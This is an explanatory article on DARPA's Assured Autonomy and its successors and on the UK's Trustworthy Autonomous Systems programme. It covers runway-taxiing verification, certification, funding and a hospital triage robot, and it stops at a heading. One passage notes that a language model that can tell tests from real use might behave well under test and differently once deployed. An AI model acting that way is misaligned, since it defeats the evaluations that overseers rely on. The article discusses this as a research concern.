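# What public research programmes on trustworthy autonomous systems have produced for AI safety

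## What do trustworthy autonomy and frontier AI safety mean?

Research on trustworthy autonomous systems covers how engineers can make machines that act largely on their own, such as self-driving cars, drones and care robots, safe and show that they are safe. Frontier AI safety is the corresponding work on the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them. Governments have funded much of the research on autonomous systems, including the Assured Autonomy programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the United Kingdom's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Frontier AI safety work is centred in the companies that build the models, with government institutes as outside testers. Researchers in the two fields use many of the same terms, but not always with the same meanings.

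### A drone on a runway

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) defines an autonomous system as one that involves software, machines and people, and can act with little or no human supervision. People belong in the definition because even a driverless machine has someone who sends it out and someone who may have to stop it.

One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for DARPA's programme to taxi an aircraft along a runway by camera. Several research groups have worked on versions of it. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one for an unmanned aircraft, with a camera on the wing that films the runway ahead. From these images, a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error)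 and the angle between its nose and the line of the runway (the heading error). A conventional controller uses those estimates to steer.

The controller can be very simple. In the version that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) examines, with a Cessna in place of the drone, it is one line:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, p the cross-track error and θ the heading error. An engineer chose this formula, and anyone can check it. If the aircraft is 2 metres to one side and points straight down the runway, the result is −1.48, a turn back towards the line. A training procedure set the numbers in the network, adjusting them until the estimates fitted a set of example images. The network, unlike the controller, is therefore a learning-enabled component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from a learning process. The term is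 from *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's summary of its programme.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the vocabulary of assurance

Suppose the drone's operator watches it taxi perfectly on ten bright mornings and then stops watching. The operator's confidence is trust, and trustworthiness is whether the drone deserves that confidence, for example at dusk. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) explains that people who overtrust a technology may use it where it is unsafe, while people who underestimate it may leave a good tool unused. The researchers Lee and See called the state in between "calibrated trust", which *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes as confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do.

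Institutions differ on how much they concern themselves with trust. The hub of the UK programme set out to make systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", in the words of Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration deliberately avoids speaking of trust in AI, because treating software like a person blurs the designer's responsibility for it. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, keep the word trustworthiness but tie it to an objective assessment of the system against standards. That is the sense that matters for most engineering work, and it can only be applied where a suitable standard exists.

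A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Boeing's specification for the taxiing system was that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wrote this in a logic for statements about time, as □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error and the box means "always". Many of their tests started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line, where it would break the rule at once, so for those tests they used a weaker version that required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the line within ten seconds and then stay there.

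Verification is the work of showing that a system meets its specification. Fremont and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for cases where the system failed to do so. They ran more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs of 30 seconds each, choosing the daylight hour, weather and starting position at random. The system met the weaker specification in only 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failing cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller. Such testing can find failures but cannot rule them out in untested cases. Formal verification aims to rule them out by mathematical proof for every case that a model of the system covers.

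Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. A drone could stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline and still hit a parked fuel truck, because the rule does not cover obstacles. The centreline rule stands in for a safety objective. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a similar taxiing example, in which the objective is to keep the aircraft from running off the side of the runway. Possible causes of running off include a malfunctioning controller and markings that the camera cannot see.

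The simulated failures also had a pattern. The system performed well in the late morning and poorly soon after dawn. It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the painted lines disappear. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, which the researchers traced to the aircraft's own shadow moving through the picture. The fluctuations disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. An engineer could respond by declaring that the drone may taxi only in the late morning and only on runways without crossings. The declared place, weather, speed and task in which a system is meant to work safely are called its operational design domain. Restricting this domain narrows the safety claim without changing the drone, and somebody still has to notice when the drone operates outside it.

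*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the slides that introduced DARPA's programme to bidders, defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which does not require any evidence. The FAA defines it more strictly, as the activities and documents that give enough justification for judging the risks acceptable. In this stricter sense, assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe in its intended use, and the work of earning that confidence. Engineers often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

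### Why older certification fails

Aviation already has a demanding way of approving software, and its record is very good. Engineers derive written requirements for each system from those for the aircraft, then requirements for each piece of software from those for the system, and they can explain every step. In the drone, they can trace "stay within 1.5 metres" to the controller's formula this way, but not to any of the two million numbers in the network. The FAA describes the links as broken here because the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the trained network directly, or show that they together satisfy the requirement above.

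Neural networks also lack inspectable code. Reviewers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, since a branch that never ran may hide an error. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they face the problem as applicants for certification. For the drone, one photograph taken at noon would achieve full coverage without testing how the network handles afternoon shadows. More testing is not an easy solution either. Neema cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that testing self-driving cars on the road in the traditional way would take 11 billion miles and 500 years,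 and cost $6 billion.

The older methods are also designed for systems that stop changing once they are in service. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Each new version of a learned AI can go through assurance again, which matters even when the new version is better. After Fremont and colleagues retrained the taxiing network on more varied images, the best of their general-purpose versions left the runway in 0.6% of runs instead of 9.1%, but it still handled the runway crossing badly. A drone that retrained itself every night would have replaced its approved network by morning. Such a system has no fixed version to approve, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic.

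Existing certification processes can work in the easiest cases. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Its function is advisory and of low criticality, and the pilot always decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that existing processes can certify such algorithms if the applicant provides enough evidence. Certification becomes harder when a wrong output could do serious harm before a person steps in.

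Regulators are slowly extending the old framework to meet it. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance": planned, systematic work to show that errors in a learning process have been found and corrected, and that the result will also work on new data. A joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE follows the same idea. According to the two bodies' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that do not adapt in service, and will exclude the two highest of aviation's five levels of criticality, those for failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. The bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had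 not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI rules.

### What frontier AI developers do, and what they fear

Frontier AI safety practice in 2026 combines testing, safeguards and disclosure. Nobody certifies a frontier model the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. Developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into a well-defended computer network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Red teams of people or other models try to make the model behave in forbidden ways. Safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who can use it. Once the model is in use, developers monitor conversations and, increasingly, the actions of agents. The leading companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model's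 abilities cross some threshold, and risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low.

The engineers of the taxiing drone would recognise much of this. In both fields, training produces behaviour that nobody specified, conditions in use differ from those in testing, people can trust the system too much, and someone must decide on incomplete evidence whether to release it.

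The two fields mainly try to prevent different things. Work on autonomous systems grew out of safety engineering, where the typical accident begins with failing equipment or a human mistake, such as when a camera misreads a shadow or an operator sends the drone out at dawn. Frontier developers worry about such errors too, but their frameworks centre on misuse, where the model does what a user with harmful aims wants, and on misaligned goals, where the model's behaviour steers towards outcomes its developers did not intend. These concerns overlap somewhat. Neema's slides already included a call for safety guarantees in "adversarial environments", and EASA (2026), in a paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists misuse and cyber threats among the risks to monitor after deployment.

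Misaligned goals pose the greatest challenge to the older idea that test results are evidence of how a system will behave in real use. If shadows cause a network to make errors on an airfield, they will also cause errors in a good simulator, so the test result carries over. But a language model that can tell a test from real use may behave well when tested and differently when deployed, in which case passing many tests is much weaker evidence than it seems.

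Specifications are a second difficulty. The runway example has a precise limit of 1.5 metres, but even driving has nothing that exact. Under the British Highway Code, which Abeywickrama and colleagues give as an example, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can but not "cut in", and they must judge for themselves what that means. A general-purpose model takes requests on nearly any subject from nearly anyone, so its operational design domain is hard even to write down, and a rule such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" is much too imprecise for a computer to check as a formula.

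### Four levels of uptake

How far a result has travelled from one field to the other is easy to exaggerate, so it helps to grade it. Imagine that a public programme pays for a runtime monitor for the taxiing drone, a component that watches the camera images in operation and stops the aircraft when they look unlike anything in the training data. Its uptake in frontier AI could reach any of four levels:

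1. **Cited.** A paper on the safety of chatbots mentions the drone monitor in its survey of earlier work and makes no further use of it.
2. **Adapted in research on frontier models.** A university team rebuilds the monitor to flag unusual requests to a large language model, and measures how many attacks it catches.
3. **In routine use.** A developer runs the rebuilt monitor on all its customers' traffic, or a government evaluator makes it part of its standard tests.
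4. **Relied on in a release decision.** The developer releases a model partly because the monitor catches enough attacks, and would have held the model back without it.

The levels measure use, but developers can use a method heavily without having got it from the programme that also worked on it. For example, Neema's 2017 slides present assurance cases, another name for safety cases, as existing practice that DARPA wanted to extend to learning systems. A frontier developer who writes a safety case today may have learned the form from a DARPA project or from the older safety engineering that DARPA also drew on. Showing that a method came from a particular programme takes more than resemblance. It requires evidence such as a citation where the method is introduced, reused code, or a researcher who brought the method from one project to the other.

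## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme build?

Assured Autonomy produced software tools that look for unsafe behaviour in vehicles with learning-enabled components, prove that some kinds of unsafe behaviour cannot happen, or detect it during operation. Research teams tried the tools on an aircraft, an Army off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. DARPA announced the programme in August 2017 and planned four years of work, starting in 2018. A published case study of the taxiing aircraft shows step by step how one of these tools works.

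### Assurance that continues after deployment

Sandeep Neema, the programme's first manager, wanted developers to state their safety goals explicitly and collect evidence that their particular system met them. Most existing standards instead prescribe a development process. In 2017 one popular idea for approving self-driving cars was to show an "equivalent level of safety" by driving the car until its accident rate was demonstrably no worse than the known rate for human drivers. DARPA (2017) rejected this as the sole method because it would take too many physical trials. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

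DARPA called its aim "continual assurance". Engineers assure the system provisionally when they design it, then keep checking and updating that assurance while it operates. For example, the designers of the taxiing drone from the previous section might be able to show that it stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline, provided that the camera images resemble the training images. In its briefing for bidders, DARPA called this "conditional evidence". At dusk the images may no longer resemble the training images, and the evidence would then not support the claim. An onboard system has to detect this and make the drone slow down or stop.

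### What the call asked for

DARPA published the call for proposals (HR001117S0045) in mid-August 2017 and gave bidders until 19 October. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) lists four technical areas. Teams in "design for assurance" would build tools to model, test and verify a system before use. Teams in "assurance monitoring and control" would build components that watch the system as it runs, along with learning algorithms that respect safety constraints. Teams in "dynamic assurance" would combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case that a computer could re-evaluate during operation. The fourth group would supply the vehicles and test problems.

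The briefing also had numerical targets:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | 10 or more dimensions, without learning-enabled components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learning-enabled components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 of high complexity |
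| Extra computing load from monitoring | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the safety case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as the aircraft's speed, heading or distance from the centreline. The last row is the boldest, since it would cut the number of physical trials engineers needed from at least 10,000 to between 10 and 100. The figures show how ambitious the programme was, but DARPA labelled them as illustrations and told bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods.

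DARPA illustrated the programme's phases with a hypothetical autonomous ship. In the first phase, the ship would recognise other vessels and avoid collisions under the international rules of navigation. Later it would learn to trail a vessel that was trying to get away, and its safety case would have to cover the learned tactics too. The programme itself used three other kinds of vehicle, although DARPA had expected to fund two.

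DARPA also required teams that built tools to plan for using them on both of the expected platforms, which would show whether a method worked beyond the vehicle it was designed for. A company chosen to supply a platform could not also win a contract to build the tools, which would separate the people setting the problems from the people solving them.

### Money and teams

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in fiscal 2018, $17.52 million in 2019, and a request for $25.55 million in 2020. It gives no total for the programme. The three amounts add up to $58.77 million, but the 2020 amount was only a request, and the sum leaves out all later years and some fiscal 2017 money, of which $620,478 went to HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California.

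DARPA received 34 offers in the competition and awarded HRL $9.96 million in May 2018, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, a record of federal contract data. The contract's maximum value later rose to $12.6 million, of which the government had committed $11.1 million by May 2024. The end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024, so at least one part of the programme could run more than two years beyond its original four.

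The other teams mixed companies and universities. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Galois, a software verification company, had partners at Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. The University of California, Berkeley, Vanderbilt University, the University of Pennsylvania and the contractor SGT also took part. The programme also made an award outside the United States, to SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, which announced it in March 2018 (SAIL, 2018).

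According to Neema's map of roles in the panel slides *Should You Rely on That AI?* (Rogers, Zacharias and colleagues, 2021), Boeing supplied the air platform and Northrop Grumman the underwater one. For the ground platform, the map lists an Army vehicle centre and HRL, which it also lists among the builders of verification tools. The organisations setting problems were therefore less separate from those solving them for the ground platform than for the other two.

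### Three demonstrations in the first phase

The first phase ended with demonstrations on all three platforms, which DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes.

Berkeley, Collins and SGT worked with Boeing on the taxiing aircraft. They connected their tools to a flight simulator and to a small test aircraft, then set it the tasks of following the centreline and avoiding obstacles on the runway. They used Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit to help analyse the system at the design stage, and added an "eyes-closed" safety kernel that detects unusual inputs during operation and picks a safe response. During the live exercise the tools detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera picture was noisy or blocked, they stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

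Collins Aerospace separately demonstrated its own monitoring system on Boeing's platform, using a learning component with a simulated defect. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. A planted defect is a reasonable first test because the engineers know when the monitor should react, but it is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle defects nobody has thought of. DARPA's account of the live exercise doesn't include the number of runs, missed obstacles or needless stops, so it shows that the tools could work together on a real aircraft but not how reliable they were.

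On land, HRL and the Army used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. It had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A learning-enabled component sorted the points into ground and everything else, and anything that stuck up from the ground was a possible obstacle. HRL first used mathematical reasoning to work out when the AI could behave badly, then simulated those circumstances to check that they led to unsafe behaviour. The team moved to the physical vehicle only after the simulations.

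HRL's method also used computer-checked proofs of safety. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the learning-enabled components, and a model always simplifies. For example, if the model assumes that tyres grip as they do on dry soil, the vehicle could slide into a rock on wet clay even though the proof is correct. HRL therefore added a monitor that measured how far the real system deviated from the model. DARPA reported that the lidar method satisfied its mathematical correctness properties and performed significantly better than a baseline system, but gave no figures for the improvement.

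The underwater team, from Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman, had a vehicle inspect infrastructure on the seafloor without a map of the area. The vehicle had to monitor its own operating conditions and change its plan when necessary. It needed only basic guidance from an operator, who would previously have had to write detailed instructions in many steps. It also completed in one mission work that would typically have taken several, and used much less time and energy. These are benefits of autonomy more than of assurance, because a vehicle can finish its inspection faster and still be more likely to hit a pipeline. DARPA did not report a collision or failure rate.

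The underwater work relied on ALC, a toolchain that Vanderbilt built for designing and assuring systems with learning-enabled components. Engineers can use ALC to draw the system's architecture, collect data, train a network, evaluate and verify it, and install the software on the vehicle. Doing all of this in one environment makes it easier to match the evidence to the right version of the network, which is useful because test results may not hold after the network is retrained.

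Neema said that "important work needs to be done in subsequent phases" before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. The second phase was meant to make the tools more mature, scale them up and cover more hazards. It was also meant to improve how the vehicles coped with changes in their environment and responded when something went wrong.

### VerifAI and Scenic on the taxiing aircraft

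The case study by Fremont and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, shows in detail what one of these tools does. VerifAI runs a whole system in simulation, network and controller together, and searches for conditions in which it breaks its specification. Engineers describe those conditions in Scenic, a programming language that also came out of Berkeley. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes by giving ranges and probabilities where an ordinary simulation script would give fixed values. In plain words, a program for the taxiing tests could read:

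```
time of day:  anywhere from 6:00 to 18:00
weather:      clear, cloudy or rainy
aircraft:     up to 8 m left or right of the centreline,
              pointing within 30 degrees of straight ahead,
              anywhere along the first 2,000 m of runway
```

**Sampling.** VerifAI draws one scene from the description, say 7:40 in the morning with light rain and the aircraft 5 metres left of the line. The flight simulator produces the picture the camera would see. The network estimates the aircraft's position from the picture, the controller steers, the aircraft moves, and the simulator produces the next picture. A small error in one estimate may correct itself a moment later, or it may push the aircraft somewhere the network handles even worse. Testing the network on separate photographs would miss both effects.

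**Scoring.** Each run yields a record of the cross-track error p(t), the distance from the centreline at each time t. A plain pass or fail would discard most of this information, so VerifAI can translate a requirement in temporal logic into a number, usually called its robustness and written ρ. For the strict requirement that the aircraft must always stay within 1.5 metres, the number is

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |p(t)|)

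which is the smallest safety margin at any moment of the run. A positive score means that the aircraft kept to the rule, and a negative one means that it broke it. The weaker requirement, which allows ten seconds to reach the line, becomes:

ρ = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 of [ min over s ≤ t ≤ 30 of (1.5 − |p(t)|) ]

The maximum means that the score is counted from the best moment s within the first ten seconds. Suppose the aircraft begins 5 metres out and gets close to the line after eight seconds. Its largest deviation from then on is 1.1 metres, at second 20. It scores 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 under the strict rule and 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4 under the weaker one. If it instead drifted 4 metres off the line at second 25, it would score 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 under the weaker rule.

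The simplest strategy is to keep drawing scenes at random, but VerifAI can also use the scores to choose the next scenes. For instance, if a run at 7:40 passes with a margin of only 0.05 metres, a search algorithm will try similar scenes, since a slightly earlier hour or a slightly worse angle may make the aircraft fail. Such a search tends to find failures with fewer simulations. However, because it favours bad cases, the proportion of failing runs no longer measures how common failure is.

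The original taxiing system's failure rates were measured on random scenes, so they estimate how often it failed, but only for the mix of scenes in the tests.

**Diagnosing and retraining.** VerifAI keeps a table of the failing scenes, which engineers can search for common features, such as a time soon after dawn or a position at the runway crossing. These patterns only suggest a cause, which engineers can test with further simulations, as Fremont and colleagues did by switching off the shadows. Their retraining then cut runway departures from 9.1% of runs to 0.6% in the best general-purpose version.

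This large improvement came from a fairly ordinary remedy, better training data, and the tool showed which data the network lacked. The result still falls well short of a safety guarantee, since 0.6% is about one run in 170. Even if a network passed 4,000 random runs without a failure, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/4,000, or one in 1,300. That figure also assumes that the simulated mornings are enough like real ones.

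### What the later phases left behind

For 2020, DARPA planned verification methods that would scale to larger systems and monitors that would detect when operating conditions drifted away from the training data. It also wanted to know how far the results depended on the assumptions in the researchers' models. In October 2021, when the programme was originally scheduled to be in its third phase, William Scherlis, who headed the DARPA office that ran it, illustrated it with a slide in *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021). The slide features a neural network for processing sonar, Northrop Grumman's Iver3 underwater vehicle and an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once.

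Neither these slides nor DARPA's account of the first phase gives results against the 2017 targets, such as handling a system with 100 dimensions or reducing monitoring overhead to 10%.

The lasting product was meant to be a public toolbox. Barve (2021), in *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*, describes a website where users can run the tools through a managed web interface, with documentation, video demonstrations and examples. The introduction to the portal includes no commitment to maintain the tools after the programme, which matters for anyone thinking of building on them. Besides VerifAI, the teams' tools and methods included:

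| Tool | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ALC | Vanderbilt | Designing, training, verifying and installing learning-enabled components in one environment |
| Copilot | Galois and NASA | A language for writing runtime monitors |
| Run-time assurance architecture | Collins Aerospace and partners | Stepping in when a learning-enabled component misbehaves |
| Safety analysis toolkit | HRL | Working out when a neural network is unsafe to use |

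Some of the tools, including Copilot, also existed outside the programme. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes Copilot as a language that the company created with NASA and chose for this project. Galois planned to use it for monitors that would detect when a design assumption no longer held, reassess the level of assurance, and then warn the user or change the system's behaviour.

The programme also left behind a research community. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists workshops on AI safety, international collaborations and a competition for neural network verification tools among its results, and mentions a plan to release the toolbox through a Defense Department platform. Research groups tend to test a new verifier on problems that suit it. A competition can help by setting common problems, which make the tools comparable and show which ones can handle larger networks.

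By May 2022, the Pentagon listed William Martin as the lead of Assured Autonomy. According to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, Neema left the agency that September and had also conceived the programme that followed Assured Autonomy.

### Two successors, ANSR and AI Quantified

DARPA issued the call for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) in June 2022. DARPA (2022) acknowledged that high levels of autonomy remained out of reach despite progress in machine learning and assurance technologies. It saw weaknesses in both main ways of building AI. Machine learning needs too much data and computing power, and its results are opaque and fragile. Systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

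ANSR therefore seeks algorithms that combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning from the start. In a taxiing aircraft, a neural network might estimate that the centreline has suddenly moved 5 metres to the left, and a reasoning component might reject this because painted lines do not move. Much of Assured Autonomy had put tests, proofs and monitors around a network without changing its inner workings. ANSR tries to change the design so that engineers can inspect and prove more about it.

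DARPA had chosen the research teams by September 2023. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, informally described trust as confidence that an autonomous system can perform an "underspecified task". This differs considerably from the runway task, where success meant staying within 1.5 metres of a line.

In 2024 DARPA launched AI Quantified, a programme whose scope extends beyond vehicles. It aims to develop mathematical guarantees about when an AI system will or will not have a given ability, and why. A taxiing network has one known job, which it must be shown to do safely. With a general-purpose model, developers first have to find out what it can do, mostly by testing it on large collections of questions. The theory that AI Quantified aims to develop would let them predict performance on tasks outside those collections.

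## What did the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme produce?

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme funded a much wider range of subjects than DARPA's, from proofs about moving machines to a jazz quartet with three AI players. Its results include methods for protecting drones against attack and a hospital robot that researchers have tried with patients. Very little of the work dealt with large language models, which received more attention under the programme's successor, Responsible AI UK.

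### A hub, six nodes and £33 million

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for the programme from its Strategic Priorities Fund, and UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council managed it. The programme began in 2020 with a hub at the University of Southampton, in partnership with King's College London and the University of Nottingham. Southampton professor Sarvapali Ramchurn directed the hub. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) mentions over 60 further partners, including Microsoft Research, IBM and Boeing.

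Six research projects, called nodes, followed later that year. According to UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, they covered functionality (led by Bristol), governance and regulation (Edinburgh), resilience (York), trust (Heriot-Watt), verifiability (Leicester) and security (Lancaster). Early plans also included a seventh node, on responsibility, which appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation*. UKRI later funded work on responsibility through separate grants. One grant, worth over £559,000, funded a project called Making Systems Answer for 30 months from January 2022. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*, its philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists wanted to make systems more answerable to the people who rely on them.

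Different sources give slightly different sums for the same things:

- **The whole programme.** UKRI announced £33 million. The technical annex to the fund's evaluation, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), lists £33.9 million. The announcement probably just left off the last £0.9 million.
- **The hub.** Southampton's announcement gives £12 million, and King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) gives £11.7 million, which rounds to the same figure.
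- **Small projects.** The hub also gave out grants for small, early-stage projects, a scheme it called pump-priming. King's College London puts the budget at £4 million. Slides from March 2021 by Middleton, a Southampton computer scientist on one of the hub's committees, put it at up to £5 million, but at "100% FEC", the full economic cost of the research. UK research councils normally pay 80% of that cost, and 80% of £5 million is £4 million.

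With seven nodes at about £3 million each, the hub and nodes would have cost £32.7 million. With six, the total is £29.7 million. The roughly £3 million not spent on a seventh node may have paid for the responsibility grants.

### Why a safety programme paid for law and art

DARPA mostly studied whether a system deserves confidence, while the UK programme also studied whether people would trust it, and on what terms. However strong the proof that the taxiing drone from the earlier sections stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline, ground crews may still refuse to work near it, and the airport may not know who pays if it damages another aircraft.

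Genetically modified crops and fracking had already shown in Britain that the public can turn against a technology whatever engineers think of it. Horizon mentions both in its description of the hub, and concludes that autonomous systems need to pass objective assurance and certification as well as the more subjective judgement of users, industry and the public.

A proposal for verification research alone would also have been a poor fit for the programme's funding. The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which UKRI had set up partly to increase interdisciplinary research, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council was one of the programme's partners.

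Middleton's slides divide the agenda into the design process, operations and societal acceptance. The first two resemble DARPA's programme. Design includes verification and assurance cases, and operations includes monitoring and resilience to failure. Societal acceptance covers regulation, accountability, ethics, public perceptions and skills. The programme's three formal objectives were to build a research community, fund "creative and adventurous" research and engage with people outside that community. These objectives include no technical target comparable to the numbers DARPA used to illustrate its aims, such as verifying a system with 100 dimensions, so it is harder to tell whether the UK programme met them.

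### What the 2024 showcase displayed

In March 2024 the programme presented its results over two days in London. The printed guide, TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), describes 26 exhibits in a line or two each. Some would fit under more than one heading, but sorted by main subject they divide as follows:

| Main subject | Exhibits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, rights and inclusion | 6 | Giving accountable people enough knowledge and control in healthcare |
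| Arts and public engagement | 5 | An AI that plays folk tunes in response to a musician |
| Health, care and education | 4 | Kaspar, a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect |
| Robots and swarms | 4 | Grippers that adapt to different objects |
| Farming and forestry | 2 | Early detection of forest pests |
| Security | 2 | Security of future transport systems |
| Verification and testing | 2 | A framework for verifying complex autonomous systems |
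| Training of researchers | 1 | The programme's skills scheme |

Four of the 26 exhibits (15%) were mainly about verification or security. The two nodes working on those subjects had a similar share of the funding, about £6 million of the £33 million (18%). One of the two verification exhibits was about testing rather than proof. It was an interface that lets engineers create driving scenarios for a simulator through dialogue.

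No exhibit was mainly about safe learning. Several used systems that learn from data, such as a decision aid for oesophageal cancer, but none of the descriptions presents a method for keeping a system within safety limits while it learns.

None of them mentions a large language model either, although ChatGPT had been out for 15 months. The descriptions are so short that the driving interface, or a robot that translated between languages, could have used one without the guide mentioning it. But the list of speakers also suggests that large language models were not a focus, since it includes people from the self-driving companies Wayve and Oxa and the defence companies BAE Systems and Thales, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

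### DAISY, a robot for the emergency department

DAISY is a prototype humanoid robot that does the first assessment of patients in a hospital emergency department. Nurses normally do this assessment, called triage, to decide who needs care most urgently. A University of York team built DAISY with one of the hub's small grants.

The patient enters symptoms on a touch screen. DAISY then gives instructions for using devices that measure temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. It uses the answers and measurements to generate a report for a clinician.

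Much of what the team learned came from trying to make these steps work. University of York's *Outcomes* reports that patients made errors even with simple devices. For instance, hair could spoil a forehead temperature reading, and people put the blood pressure cuff on wrongly. Triage systems tend to assume that every measurement is available, so the team recommends including incomplete records in training and testing. Otherwise, a skipped step would put the system outside the conditions it was tested in.

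Hospital records caused a less obvious problem. To test DAISY, the team needed to know how urgent each patient had seemed at triage, but the records often held the final diagnosis instead, which doctors reached after further tests. For example, a patient might arrive with mild chest pain and be diagnosed with a heart attack after a blood test hours later. DAISY has to judge urgency before anyone has taken blood, so that diagnosis is not a fair standard for testing it.

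The team also interviewed NHS staff, who could imagine DAISY shortening waits and picking out patients who needed urgent attention. They wanted evidence of reliability and regulatory approval first, as well as an explanation of how the system reached its conclusions. Several considered medicine partly an art, which they did not expect DAISY to practise. They saw it as a support or second resource in triage.

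Staff at Scarborough Hospital then began working with the robot in March 2025, according to York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025). In the study, patients use DAISY in a private cubicle for up to 30 minutes with a researcher present. They then return to their old place in the normal queue, so the robot neither speeds up nor delays their care.

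The trial team planned to recruit 100 patients, according to the ISRCTN registry entry, *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024). *DAISY*, a copy of the record in another registry, lists 156 participants and a completion date of 31 March 2026. The team intended to publish by the end of June 2026, but the ISRCTN entry, last edited in June 2025, has no results.

The study mainly tests whether patients accept the robot, although its title mentions "safety and performance". Its primary measure is whether DAISY generates a report, and its secondary measures are questionnaires about engagement and satisfaction. The researchers also planned to compare the reports with clinicians' opinions, which would provide better evidence about safety. However, they excluded patients with reduced consciousness and those who needed urgent transfer to resuscitation, which protects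 these patients but leaves out those for whom a triage mistake would be most dangerous.

The sample is also small. Even if DAISY made no dangerous error with any of the 156 participants, the statistical rule used for the taxiing aircraft in the previous section would give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/156, or one in 52.

### Proofs about moving machines

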